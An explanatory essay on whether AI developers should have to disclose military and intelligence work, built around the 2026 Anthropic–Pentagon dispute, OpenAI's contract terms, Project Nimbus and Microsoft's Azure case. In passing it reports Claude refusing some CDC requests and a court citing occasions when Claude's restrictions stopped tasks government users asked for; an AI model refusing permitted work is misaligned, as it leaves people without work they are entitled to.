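# Should AI developers have to disclose military and intelligence work?

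## How AI developers came to work for armed forces and intelligence agencies

AI developers are the companies that train large AI models and sell access to them. Most of their customers are civilian, but since about 2024 US military and intelligence agencies have also used their models, for work that includes analysing intelligence and planning operations. Much of that work is secret. Whether the law should oblige developers to disclose it, to the public or to a smaller audience such as a regulator, became a pressing question in the United States in early 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, fell out with the Pentagon over two uses of its technology. (The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025.)

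### What developers supply

The simplest product is access to a general model, much as any business would buy it. In December 2025 the Pentagon announced GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff commercial models, first Google's Gemini and then OpenAI's ChatGPT. These models carry restrictions meant for all customers, which can interfere with an agency's work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, according to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), an order by the federal trial court for the Northern District of California in a lawsuit that Anthropic later brought.

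Since March 2025 the Pentagon has had Claude Gov, a set of custom models for national security users. Anthropic's usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with its models, was looser for the Pentagon than for commercial buyers. By January 2026 it allowed the Pentagon to use them for offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The federal court for the Northern District of California records that Anthropic cannot enforce the remaining limits by technical means, read the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or switch off a model once it is in place. This limits what a disclosure law could achieve, because a company cannot report what it does not know. In June 2026 an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether Claude had played a part in a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, and he said that Anthropic did not know.

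Other agreements fund prototypes, which the developer and customer use to work out together what a model can do for a military task. Developers also install models on classified networks, which are closed systems for information that a government has marked as secret because its release could damage national security. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, Anthropic said it was the first frontier developer on those networks and had supported the US military since June 2024. Developers also supply engineers who fit the models to the customer's work, and some of these engineers are placed with military units.

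A good part of this work passes through other firms. Claude Gov reached the Pentagon on the platforms of partners such as Palantir, a data-analysis contractor. Defence contractors also built Claude into their own products. A list of Anthropic's direct contracts with the Pentagon would therefore have missed some of its military work.

### From Project Maven to the classified networks

The best-known early fight over such work was at Google. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the technology without announcing it. Journalists revealed the work in March 2018. Several thousand employees signed a protest letter, and some resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, a pledge it dropped in February 2025.

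By July 2025 the companies were competing for military business, and the Pentagon had agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The sums actually paid may be much lower. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years, and the federal court for the Northern District of California described its purpose as integrating and optimising AI across the department.

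In 2026 more of the work moved onto classified networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, said in February that commercial models would go onto both unclassified and classified systems. On 27 February OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks, hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute that led to the break began in the autumn of 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic started discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon insisted that Anthropic drop every usage restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two restrictions. It would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved.

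Anthropic had different reasons for the two refusals. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) objected that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, though he allowed that such weapons "may prove critical" to national defence one day. Anthropic objected to surveillance because it thought the law was too loose. US agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. A promise to stay within the law therefore did not address the company's concern.

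The Pentagon held that no supplier should have a veto over military operations. On 9 January 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, had ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If he did not, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, and it restricts the supplier's use in government contracts. Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

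At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation, also on social media, and added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal letter, which reached the company on 4 March, was much narrower. It covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, as Amodei (2026) pointed out in *Where things stand with the Department of War*. On the morning of 4 March, Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft terms, writing that "we are very close here".

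Anthropic sued on 9 March. Reports since then have correctly described two designations under two statutes, one struck down and one upheld. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary from a technology trade association, explains that Hegseth's determination of 3 March had two separate legal bases. The challenge to one went to the trial court in California. The challenge to the other could go only to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which ruled in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

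| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |

In the first case Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no proper chance to respond beforehand. Lin also held that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a risk. In its original memo, the Pentagon had warned of back doors and of a supplier that might disable its model during a war. By the summer the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its remaining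 claim was that it could not trust the company. The ruling permanently barred enforcement of the measures, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*, but left the Pentagon free to buy from other suppliers.

The second statute is broader, covering the risk that any person may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it so as to "deny" its function. CCIA reports, with some alarm, that the majority read "manipulate" to mean skilful control, with no need for a bad motive. On that reading, the statute can cover a supplier that trains restrictions into its model and also holds the customer to contractual limits. The D.C. Circuit pointed to occasions when Claude's restrictions had stopped tasks that government users requested, and to a recent disagreement over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation then under way.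 Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

The difference in wording explains how one designation could be blocked while the other stayed in effect, but not why the two courts disagreed about motive. Lin saw retaliation for speech, while the D.C. Circuit saw a response to a supplier that had refused a term the Pentagon thought essential.

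Neither ruling has ended the dispute. ABC News reported that the August decision was still in effect when the appeals court ruled. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the second case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree. By early October the Pentagon had said that it no longer used Anthropic's products and had removed them from the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that shares its name with the project Google left.

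### An argument over terms nobody could read

Amodei and Michael argued over contract wording from December to March, trading draft clauses by email that almost no one outside the dispute could see. Newspapers relied on "people familiar with the matter". Readers had to rely on Amodei's statement that the two disputed uses had never been part of Anthropic's contracts, and Trump's statement that the company was trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution.

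Michael wrote in an internal memo that Anthropic had asked for an approval role in operational decisions, but Amodei told the public that the company had never tried to limit the military's use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". The court file shows that Michael was referring to a meeting on 4 December. By his account, Anthropic said there that the Pentagon could telephone in real time to ask for an exception to one of the two limits. Readers might see that offer as flexibility or as a veto, but outsiders could assess it only because Anthropic went to court and the government had to produce its records.

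The Pentagon's reasoning was just as hard to find out. Anthropic did not see the documents behind the March determination until after it sued. Hegseth notified congressional committees by letter, as § 3252 requires, but the federal court for the Northern District of California noted that the letters did not describe what milder measures the Pentagon had considered.

OpenAI's deal caused the same trouble. In a memo to staff that leaked in early March, Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater". He apologised for the memo's tone the next day, but said that even OpenAI had since called the deal confusing. Who was right depended on a contract that the public had not seen, though OpenAI has since published some of its terms and other contract papers have come out.

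Speaking openly may also have counted against Anthropic. In the memo justifying the designation, Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. Lin treated this as direct evidence of retaliation. The appeals court held that the cause was Anthropic's refusal to sign, not its support for regulating AI. While that disagreement lasts, a developer considering publishing its military terms voluntarily has some reason not to. Mandatory disclosure would at least remove the suspicion that a company had gone public to gain leverage in a negotiation.

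### Who might be told

The dispute affected several possible audiences for disclosure besides "the public". Citizens pay for the contracts and may themselves be under surveillance. Investors want to know how winning or losing a contract affects a company's value. Anthropic told the court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, and it warns of the dispute in its prospectus, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Users include the firms that build on a model, and more than a hundred of them contacted Anthropic with concerns after the designation. Staff make the systems and sometimes object to who uses them. Google's staff did in 2018, and in 2026 employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor. Regulators check what companies tell investors and consumers. Legislators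 approve the spending and can change the law that "all lawful uses" refers to.

Developers can inform these groups publicly or in confidence. Anyone can read a public disclosure, including foreign intelligence services. A confidential report goes only to named recipients who must keep it secret, such as a congressional committee or a regulator whose staff hold security clearances. Only public disclosure is practical for investors, employees and users, because a prospectus is open to everyone and a secret shared with thousands of employees or millions of users will not last long. Regulators and legislators can receive a whole contract in confidence, so the worry that disclosure would help an enemy is a much weaker objection to reporting to them than to publication. But a confidential report is of no direct use to an engineer deciding whether to stay or a customer deciding whether to buy.

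## What counts as military or intelligence work, and what could be disclosed about it

A law requiring AI developers to disclose their military and intelligence work would first have to define that work. A missile is clearly a military product, but AI models are dual-use, meaning that they have both civilian and military or intelligence uses. The same model can summarise a hospital's records or intercepted messages. Governments control exports of older dual-use goods, such as machine tools, largely by listing them with technical specifications, but these can't separate civilian from military work when a hospital and an army use the same model. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but few general-purpose models have only military users.

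A poor definition also makes figures unreliable. In *The Business of Military AI*, Toh and Ayoub (2026) tried to estimate the Pentagon's AI spending but could not find a precise figure. The department requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026, but that includes a lot of hardware that is not AI and excludes AI used to forecast repairs or do office work. A developer told to report its "military revenue" would have the same problem.

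### Four possible definitions

Legislators could define the work in four ways:

- By customer: anything supplied to a defence or intelligence agency.
- By function: tasks such as targeting, surveillance and cyber operations, whoever carries them out.
- By contract: only the military or intelligence tasks that the developer has agreed to support.
- By foreseeable use: any military or intelligence use that the developer could reasonably have expected.

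They give different answers in hard cases.

| Case | Customer | Function | Contract | Foreseeable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll software for a defence ministry | Covered, needlessly | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| A model that an army reaches through a reseller or contractor | Covered only if the law counts the final user | Covered if the developer knows the task | Usually missed | Covered |
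| Israeli military intelligence storing intercepted calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service | Covered | Covered once Microsoft knew | Missed | Arguable |
| Project Nimbus, the Israeli state's cloud contract with Google and Amazon | Covered only if the law counts the final users | Covered in part | Depends on whose account of the contract is right | Covered |
| An open-weight model, which anyone can download, running on an army's own computers | Missed | Covered in theory, but the developer rarely knows | Missed | Covered, along with almost every other capable model |
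| Police and border agencies | Missed | Covered when they carry out surveillance | Missed | Covered when surveillance is likely |

### Customers and middlemen

The customer is the easiest thing to check, because a company knows who pays it. But disclosing all work for military and intelligence customers would produce many trivial entries. Michael Connor, who runs a nonprofit that helps shareholders press technology companies on ethics, points out in Open MIC's *Working with the military is lucrative* that armed forces use AI for chores such as automating invoices. He thinks people should consider defence contracts case by case. A public register that listed a payroll system alongside a targeting tool would be of little use unless it also gave the purpose of each.

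Sales through middlemen cause worse errors. Anthropic began offering Claude to the Pentagon through Palantir in 2024 and directly in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). If "customer" meant whoever paid Anthropic, the law would have missed the earlier work. It might also have missed the best-known military use of Claude, during the January 2026 raid in which US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the forces used Claude through the Palantir partnership, according to Scientific American. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cites two sources who confirmed that Claude was used during the raid, but Axios could not establish whether it was used through Palantir.

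Counting the final user would close this gap if contractors had to tell developers when they built a model into defence work. The law would also need a limit, or a weapons maker's use of Claude to write job adverts would count as military. It could use the limit in the Pentagon's letter designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which Amodei described as covering use "as a direct part of" Pentagon contracts.

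Project Nimbus is harder to classify because the buyer is a whole state. Israel's Finance Ministry oversaw the contract, which Google and Amazon won in 2021. Its mandatory users include the central bank and the airports authority, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and Israel's leading arms makers must buy from it too. A law based only on who signed the contract would exclude Nimbus, but counting every user would bring in the central bank. The sensible course is to count only the defence and intelligence share, if the supplier can separate it.

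Any list of agencies also has hard cases. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement is neither a defence nor an intelligence agency, so a customer definition would miss it. But in ImpactAlpha's *Google's business is now dependent on AI*, two investment managers who put a proposal to Alphabet's shareholders in 2026 grouped Google's work for the agency with Nimbus and the company's Pentagon work as high-risk. The US Coast Guard is harder to classify because it is a branch of the armed forces that also polices the sea. Toh and Ayoub report that it has bought a tool for collecting and analysing social media posts.

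### What the system does

Defining the work by function excludes military payroll but includes a border agency's tracking of people's movements, whichever ministry runs the agency. This definition works for a product with one purpose. It is harder to apply to a general model, which may be used for both invoices and target lists under one licence.

It is also unclear whether the law should define military work by what the model does or by what the whole system around it does. In January 2026 the Pentagon launched a $100 million contest for technology to direct swarms of drones. One successful entry, led by the software company Applied Intuition, would use OpenAI's model to turn commanders' spoken orders into machine-readable instructions, according to Toh and Ayoub. The model would be translating orders within a system that directs drones. A definition based only on the model's task would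 exclude most general models.

Legislators should also not copy the wording of the functions from developers' own policies. Irion (2026) observes in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?* that Anthropic's refusal to support mass surveillance covers only surveillance within the United States. A law limited to "domestic" surveillance would have missed the Azure case, where an American company's customer was recording Palestinians.

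That case became public in August 2025, when *The Guardian* reported that the Israeli military was using Azure to store phone calls from mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft had already reviewed its work for Israel's defence ministry and said in May, in its *statement on the issues relating to technology services in Israel and Gaza* (2025), that it had found no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms or used its technology to harm people. It opened a second review after the *Guardian* article. In a message to staff published in September, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025), Microsoft's president said that the company had cut off a unit of the ministry from certain storage and AI services.

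A definition based on the customer would have covered Microsoft's work for the ministry from the start, but the entry would have looked routine. Microsoft called the relationship a standard commercial one and listed software, professional services, cloud storage and AI services such as translation. A definition based on how the technology is used fits the surveillance exactly, but Microsoft could have reported that use only after learning of it.

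### What the developer agreed to, and what it could foresee

Developers would probably prefer to define military and intelligence work by what their contracts cover, since they always know what they have agreed to. But under that definition, they would not have to report work that a customer did in breach of its contract. The definition would have missed the surveillance on Azure, which Microsoft's standard terms forbade.

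The parties to a contract may also describe it differently. Google has long maintained that Nimbus is not meant for classified work or for military tasks connected with weapons or spying, and that its usual terms of service apply. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) quotes an Israeli government overview under which the state "may make any use of any service" in the catalogue. According to the overview, only "adjusted" terms of service apply, and the Finance Ministry keeps those confidential. Nimbus might therefore meet a contract definition on Israel's description but not on Google's. A regulator would have to read the contract itself rather than rely on the company's summary, which could determine the answer.

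A definition based on foreseeable use covers much of what the other definitions miss. Google, for example, had good reason to expect military use of its cloud. Three months before winning the Nimbus contract, it warned in an internal report that Israel might use the cloud in ways that contributed to human rights abuses, including in the West Bank. A consultancy it had hired advised it to withhold machine-learning tools from the Israeli military, according to The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025).

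But it is hard to say what counts as foreseeable. Once a developer publishes the trained parameters of an open-weight model, an army can run it without a contract and without telling anyone. The developer of any capable model can foresee that some army will use it, so a notice that armed forces might do so would apply to nearly every model and would not help readers distinguish between them. Consumer products raise the same difficulty. The Intercept (2024) reported that the Israeli military used the facial recognition in Google Photos to identify Palestinians. Foreseeability is therefore a bad standard for listing work done, though it is a good one for assessing risk before a sale.

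Defining military and intelligence work by who the customer is, including final users, seems to lead to the least harmful mistakes. The main excess would be entries for payroll systems, which developers could disclose on a one-line form. Legislators could then use what a system does to decide which entries need more detail, and to include police and border agencies that carry out surveillance. Disclosure would still miss open-weight models that an army downloads, and no duty on developers is likely to fix this, because often only the army knows it is using the model.

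### What a developer can know

The same problem arises, less severely, with ordinary customers. A developer may know what kind of use it has allowed but be unable to say whether its model played a part in a particular event. According to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, Amodei could not say whether Claude had played a part in the Minab school strike, which killed an estimated 120 children, but he said that the use had not broken Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

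Sometimes a company can't disclose how its technology is used because it has no technical means of seeing that use, as with Claude on the Pentagon's systems. Microsoft cannot see what customers do with its software on their own servers, or what Israel's defense ministry does on clouds that other companies run.

The Nimbus contract was itself an obstacle to disclosure. Google's staff expected "very limited visibility" into how Israel would use the service, and the company could not restrict what the defence ministry or the security agency moved onto it. The Intercept found in the company's papers that the plans also called for a team of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would receive information they could not share with the rest of Google. A disclosure law would have to specify whether information held only by that team counts as known to the company.

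In other cases a company chooses not to inspect its customers' content. Microsoft does not read this content when it investigates a complaint like the one about Azure, because it regards the content as private. Amazon gave a similar reason in November 2026, after *The Guardian* reported that the Israeli army had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's cloud for facial recognition. A spokesperson said Amazon had no "visibility" into what customers run there. But according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*, the army department reportedly notified Amazon of the upload. If so, Amazon could have known about the upload without inspecting the army's content.

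Microsoft's second review suggests how much a company can learn without looking at customers' content. The reviewers examined financial statements, internal documents and staff messages, and found evidence about the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services that supported parts of the *Guardian* article. Smith said the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not access. Microsoft could check a specific allegation against its own records, but those records might never have led anyone to make one.

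The law could cover what a developer knows or could learn by reasonable enquiry. If it covered only what the developer knew, it would reward companies for not looking and for signing contracts that withheld information from them. Under the broader rule, the developer would ask about the purpose before signing, get the names of final users from resellers, and check its billing records when someone makes a credible allegation. It still could not produce records from a classified network unless the law also required the Pentagon to hand them over.

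A supplier can take a risk by asking how the military uses its product. After the Maduro raid, a senior administration official told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether the military had used its software, and that the Pentagon would reconsider the partnership as a result. Anthropic denied discussing the operation with the Pentagon, or with partners such as Palantir outside routine technical discussions. If the law required suppliers to ask, their questions would be harder to read as disapproval, especially if they came at fixed times, such as at contract renewal.

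Regulators would also need to ask what a company's assurances are based on. In February 2026 a source told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had complied with its usage policy in every case. Two months later the company told the D.C. Circuit that it could not see how the military used Claude, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Both statements may have been sincere, but the company's confidence cannot have come from monitoring the military's use of Claude.

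### Six facts about a contract

A developer that knows all about a contract need not publish all of it. "Disclosing a contract" can mean giving out any of six facts:

1. That it exists. Google's internal papers mention a second Israeli contract, code-named Natrolite, for classified work. Google did not respond when The Intercept asked about its involvement.
2. Who the customer is. Microsoft has named Israel's defence ministry as a customer, but Smith did not name the unit that lost its services.
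3. What it is worth. Nimbus is worth $1.2 billion to Google and Amazon together. Google's own estimate for an Israeli data centre was $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, which included sales to civilian companies.
4. What it is for. The Pentagon's agreements of July 2025 with four AI developers were for prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, which draws on papers that the outlet sued to obtain.
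5. What terms limit the use. An amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated 27 February 2026, has a section on "System Oversight". The government blacked out all of it before releasing the papers.
6. How the customer in fact used the system. What the public knows of Claude's part in the Maduro raid comes largely from unnamed sources, and Anthropic said that it could not comment on any specific operation.

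The case for disclosing that a contract exists is fairly simple. A developer always knows that it has signed one, and reporting it costs almost nothing. Employees and shareholders cannot ask about a contract they have never heard of. An adversary usually learns little from the disclosure, and the Pentagon itself announced the agreements of July 2025. But the sale of a specialized product can reveal much more than the sale of a general model. If a small firm's only product is a tool for breaking into one kind of phone, news that an intelligence agency has bought it would warn everyone who owns that phone.

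Hardly any of this applies to the sixth fact, how the customer actually used the system. The developer often does not know this, while the government does or can find out, so the duty to report it belongs mainly with the government. Details of an operation might also show an enemy what the military had been able to see. Yet people have stronger reasons to want this fact than any of the others. Nobody can tell from Anthropic's Pentagon contract whether Claude contributed to the strike on the school in Minab. The best argument is for an investigation by people with security clearances, who could publish their findings once the operation was no longer sensitive. A running public list of uses would be much harder to defend.

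The four facts in between also matter, as Nimbus shows. Its existence has been public since 2021, when Israel's Finance Ministry announced that it would serve the country's "defense establishment", but people have argued ever since about what it is for and which terms apply, though Google knows the terms. Publishing contract language can reveal plans, and the US government cited military secrecy and corporate confidentiality when it redacted descriptions of new work in the Pentagon agreements. Limits on use are often easier to disclose without revealing operations. In February 2026, Amodei made two of Anthropic's limits public without describing any missions.

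## What the public can find out today

Anyone who wants the six facts about a contract has to piece them together from company statements, government announcements, leaks and court papers. For the large American developers, the contract's existence and customer are now usually easy to find. Its value, purpose, limits and actual use are much harder to learn, and a good deal of what is known came out against the wishes of the company or the Pentagon.

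### Nine developers compared

The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a press release of 1 May 2026, gives the broadest list. It names eight companies that had agreed to put their technology on the department's classified networks: Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Reflection and SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI. It gives no contract values and quotes no contract, and the only limit it mentions is that the use would be lawful. In July, US Senator Warren (2026) asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements and asked whether every company had signed the same terms.

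Meta was not among the eight. Since November 2024 it has allowed US defence agencies and their contractors to use its Llama models, which anyone can download, so there may be no contract to find. France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a French developer, in January 2026. An unnamed US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek, China's best-known developer, was helping the Chinese military and intelligence services, but DeepSeek's models are also free to download.

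The table covers each company's most sensitive known military work. "Volunteered" means the company published the fact, and "government" means a customer or an official did. "Forced out" means the fact emerged through a lawsuit, leak or press investigation.

| Developer and customer | Existence | Customer | Value | Purpose | Limits on use | Actual use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Pentagon | Volunteered | Volunteered | Government, for the 2025 prototype deal | Volunteered in outline; more forced out | Volunteered in part | Unknown, beyond its presence in Palantir's Maven |
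| Anthropic, Pentagon | Volunteered | Volunteered | Government, for the 2025 prototype deal | Volunteered in outline; more forced out | Two limits volunteered; more forced out | Forced out in part |
| Google, Pentagon | Forced out, then confirmed | Forced out, then confirmed | Government, for the 2025 prototype deal | Forced out in part | Forced out in part | Unknown |
| xAI, Pentagon | Government | Government | Government, for the 2025 prototype deal | Forced out in part | Forced out in part | Unknown, beyond its presence in Palantir's Maven |
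| Microsoft, Pentagon | Government | Government | Unknown | Government, in general terms | Government, in general terms | Unknown (forced out in part for Israel) |
| Amazon, Pentagon | Government | Government | Unknown | Government, in general terms | Government, in general terms | Unknown (forced out in part for Israel) |
| Meta, US agencies | Volunteered, as a permission | Volunteered, in general terms | Unknown | Volunteered in outline | Unknown | Unknown |
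| Mistral, France | Government | Government | Unknown | Government, in general terms | Unknown | Unknown |
| DeepSeek, China | Alleged by a US official | Alleged by a US official | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The public knows almost nothing about how military and intelligence agencies actually use AI models, partly because the developers often don't know either. Anthropic and OpenAI have volunteered the most, both while defending themselves in the same week of February 2026. Companies under less pressure have had less reason to publish. Amodei's 26 February statement refusing the Pentagon's terms listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses. OpenAI published parts of its contract two days later.

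For example, the public learned of Google's classified agreement with the Pentagon in April 2026 from a news site, The Information. Google then confirmed it in a statement, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), that said the company supports agencies "across both classified and non-classified projects". The full contract is classified. According to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, an anonymous source said the two sides had agreed that Google's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without human oversight, but that Google had no veto. The Next Web described these limits as advisory and reported that the government can ask Google to adjust its safety settings.

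On the same day, Bloomberg reported that Google had dropped out of the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest in February after an internal ethics review. Google had not announced its withdrawal. More than 580 employees had just signed a letter against classified work, and many of them would probably have welcomed the decision.

xAI has volunteered less about its classified work. A defence official confirmed its agreement to Axios, in *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026), which also reported that the company had accepted the "all lawful use" standard. In March the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) announced that she had asked the Pentagon for a copy. In July she was still asking how xAI's terms differed from everyone else's. Microsoft and Amazon have agreed to similar terms, according to Fortune (2026).

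### What OpenAI chose to publish

OpenAI quoted two paragraphs of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) on 28 February, the day after it announced the deal. It seems to have volunteered more contract text than any other developer in the table.

The first paragraph allows the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes" but bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The second paragraph, on intelligence work, requires the Pentagon to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment and a list of surveillance laws and orders, and bars it from using the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The Pentagon may use the system for domestic law enforcement only as far as the law allows the military to do police work.

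Nearly all of these limits repeat existing rules, so their strength depends on how strict those rules are and who can change them. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on the blog Astral Codex Ten written by anonymous readers who consulted a specialist in national security law, argues that the rules are too loose and too easy to change. The main rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate" human judgment without defining the word, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive.

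OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so a later change would not loosen the limits. The published text only partly supports this. It gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, in a sentence about testing weapons, but the sentence about human control and the clause on lawful purposes refer to law and policy without a date. The specialist the blog's contributors consulted doubted that the permitted uses would stay the same if the law changed.

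The surveillance terms drew the most criticism, and on 2 March OpenAI published two additions. The first bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The second records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. This improved on the February text, which had not mentioned purchased data, one of Anthropic's main worries.

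Critics then objected to the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". An agency that intercepts foreigners' messages also picks up many messages from Americans, and the government has long said this is lawful because the Americans are not the target. In *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, The Intercept quoted a former Pentagon official who called this wording a "get out of jail free card". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would regard compiling dossiers on citizens from existing databases as "surveillance". (Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.) The contract may define these words more tightly elsewhere, but OpenAI published no definitions.

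OpenAI also described several protections without quoting the clauses behind them:

- Control of the "safety stack", the filters and checks that OpenAI runs around its model. OpenAI said that it kept full discretion over these.
- The exclusion of intelligence agencies. OpenAI said that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, would not use the service without a new agreement. The quoted additions do not mention this.
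- What happens in a dispute. OpenAI said that it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but not who decides whether a use is lawful.
- The role of its staff. OpenAI said that engineers with security clearances would help the government, and that safety researchers would be "in the loop", but not where they would work or what they could stop.

The missing clause on the safety stack matters most. The anonymous contributors to Astral Codex Ten concluded that none of OpenAI's safeguards could enforce its limits, except perhaps technical ones that blocked some lawful uses. Without the clause, readers could not tell whether OpenAI had the right to block those uses. The Pentagon had just broken with Anthropic for insisting on restrictions, so it probably did not let OpenAI block whatever it chose. But it may have found technical filters easier to accept than a contractual ban.

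Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security work, promised a fuller explanation of the contract. A few days later, she told a critic on social media, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you." Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, told The Intercept that only the contract itself could clear up the confusion. When disclosure is voluntary, a company can quote only its most reassuring clauses.

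### What a lawsuit brought out

Some of the missing text came out in September 2026. The Intercept, with help from a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. It obtained more than 400 pages on the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and on later amendments. Officials had blacked out many passages. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, which is worth remembering when reading its comments on the company, though the quoted contract text is the government's own.)

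The biggest surprise in the 2025 contracts was how much advice the companies had agreed to give, because they and the Pentagon had publicly described the deals mainly as a way of supplying tools. All four developers would comment on the Pentagon's strategy for adopting AI, brief it on where the technology was heading, forecast the risks of future models and take part in simulated crises. Google would also brief officials on how adversaries use AI and run seminars on using it responsibly. In return, the Pentagon could give the companies test data and "appropriate briefings on DoD operational missions and threats", partly to guide their product development.

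Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of what they sell. That seems right, and the conflict is greater when the company also advises the customer on how much AI to adopt. According to the contracts, the Pentagon asked for advice because frontier developers have a clearer view than it does of what is coming. It could still ask independent experts to check that advice. The contracts show only what the parties agreed to do, and the briefings may have been few or trivial.

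The contracts also list "autonomous systems" as one area where the companies would refine their models. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, thinks this casts doubt on the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI later announced. But the phrase could also cover unarmed drones, and both companies had ruled out only some kinds of autonomous weapon.

OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026 allows the company to send engineers to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations. In its blog post the next day, OpenAI described the engineers as "helping the government", which was accurate but left out what employees and critics would most want to know. The government withheld the amendment's entire section on "System Oversight", which may contain the terms on the safety stack. If it does, OpenAI's central claim could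 be true but impossible to check.

None of the papers on Google or xAI contains an oversight section. The government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks, so the missing sections don't show that the companies have no oversight.

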